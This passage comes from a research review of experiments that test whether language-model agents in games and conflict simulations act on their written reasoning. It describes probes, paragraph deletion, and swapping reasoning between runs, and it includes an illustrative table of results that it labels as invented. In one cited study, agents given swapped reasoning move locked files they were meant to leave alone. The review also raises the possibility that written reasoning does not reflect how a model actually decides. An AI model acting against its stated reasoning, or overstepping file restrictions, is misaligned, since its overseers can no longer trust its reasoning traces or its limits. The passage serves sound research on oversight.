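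This shows that a representation of the opponent can influence a choice, but not whether the model uses it to predict the opponent or to copy it. A simple calculation from the record predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, so the representation may be little more than a count of past moves. Steering it towards "attacks often" could make the model expect an attack or give it more attacks to imitate. A comparison would require steering a representation of the payoffs, which neither this study nor the one with five programs did.

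In about 95% of the repeated games, the model would have earned more points by choosing the best reply to the belief that the probe extracted. An accurate belief about an opponent is therefore not evidence that the model calculated its move from that belief.

### Removing the reasoning in games

Adding reasoning can change how a model plays even when there is no earlier move to copy. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o played a single-round game in which four players could contribute to a shared fund. It cooperated 96% of the time when it answered directly and much less often when it reasoned step by step. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models changed their choices in the prisoner's dilemma when the payoffs changed, and their choices fit a formal model of the game better when they reasoned with more effort. Both results suggest that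 reasoning makes payoffs matter more, but neither study identifies which part of the written reasoning changed the choice.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, edited the arguments themselves. Their models played four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a grid. The researchers deleted paragraphs from the reasoning of three models and had each choose again:

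| Paragraphs deleted | Turns in which the move changed |
|---|---|
| Final decision only | 0% to 2% |
| Final decision and all discussion of the chosen move | 32% to 60% |
| Final decision and all discussion of the main alternative | 0% to 1% |
| Final decision and only the deeper lookahead on the chosen move | 3% to 5% |

The discussion of the chosen move therefore influenced many choices, but looking further ahead had little effect. When Chen and colleagues restored the deeper lookahead, the share of changed moves fell by at most 2.1 percentage points.

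In conflict simulations, that lookahead includes the other side's reply, so an agent might write at length about how Arden would respond to a strike without that prediction affecting its decision. However, the deleted lookahead could have shaped a conclusion that remained in the other paragraphs, and models may treat a crisis differently from a board game.

### Swapping the move and the reasoning

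Researchers can test whether an agent's choice follows its history or its reasoning by making the two disagree. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) did this with agents that had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. They wrote 114 pairs of histories for Qwen3-8B that differed only in whether one file was locked. Using its own reasoning, the agent moved the file in 45 pairs when the file was unlocked and in none when it was locked. When the researchers supplied the reasoning from the unlocked version, the agent moved the locked file in 43 pairs. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the history altered the choice in at most two pairs.

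Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, followed swapped reasoning in a similar test but hardly reacted to it when the lock had changed during the task. In that case, the model rarely moved the file when using its own reasoning, whether or not the file was locked, so a swap could change little.

The same test would work in a conflict simulation. Researchers could save a game just before Belmar moves and make two copies, in which Arden's last move is either a missile strike or a withdrawal. Belmar reasons about each copy, and the researchers save both texts. They then keep each text and swap Arden's move, keep each move and swap the text, and have Belmar choose without any further reasoning. These are invented results:

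| Arden's last move | Belmar's reasoning comes from | Belmar strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | The strike version | 80% |
| Strike | The withdrawal version | 30% |
| Withdrawal | The strike version | 70% |
| Withdrawal | The withdrawal version | 20% |

Swapping only Arden's move changes the rate of strikes by 10 percentage points, while swapping only the reasoning changes it by 50, so Belmar's choice depends mostly on the reasoning. About 150 runs of each combination would usually be enough to detect the 10-point effect, although researchers should spread them over many different crises.

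The result would not show that Belmar reasons about payoffs. Arden's move also influenced Belmar's written reasoning, so Belmar could have copied the move there, for example by writing "Arden has struck, so we must strike," which doesn't mention payoffs. Belmar may also just be carrying out the last sentence of its reasoning. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with the conclusion removed, and with individual claims edited. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about whether a file was locked, just one move changed, so their agents seem to have followed the plan in the text more than the facts.

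A swap can also make the original reasoning look more important than it was. On one of the question sets that Cox and colleagues used, deleting the reasoning changed few answers, but substituting a misleading argument changed more than half of them in every model. The models had not needed their own reasoning, yet they deferred to someone else's. The swap test therefore needs a condition with no reasoning at all:

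| Deleting the reasoning | Swapping the reasoning | Likely role of the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the move | Changes the move | It guided the choice |
| Leaves the move | Changes the move | It was not needed, but other text can override the choice |
| Leaves the move | Leaves the move | It justified a settled choice |
| Changes the move | Leaves the move | Writing helped, but the record outweighed conflicting text |

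Models may also detect that the text describes a strike that isn't in the record. Removing direct references to Arden's last move would reduce this problem.

For now, researchers would have to run the test mainly on open-weight models, because developers of closed models often show only summaries of their models' reasoning. The results might not apply to the closed models in Payne's tournament. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests for whether a model's written reasoning reflects its actual reasoning.

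Researchers could separate copying from payoff reasoning by varying the argument in the last round of chicken, when Belmar knows that Arden will attack. One text would correctly state that yielding earns 1 point and fighting back earns 0, and the other would reverse the numbers. Neither would recommend a move. If Belmar yields after reading the first text and fights after reading the second, the written payoffs guide its choice. If it fights in both cases, they don't, and copying or a norm of retaliation becomes a more likely explanation.
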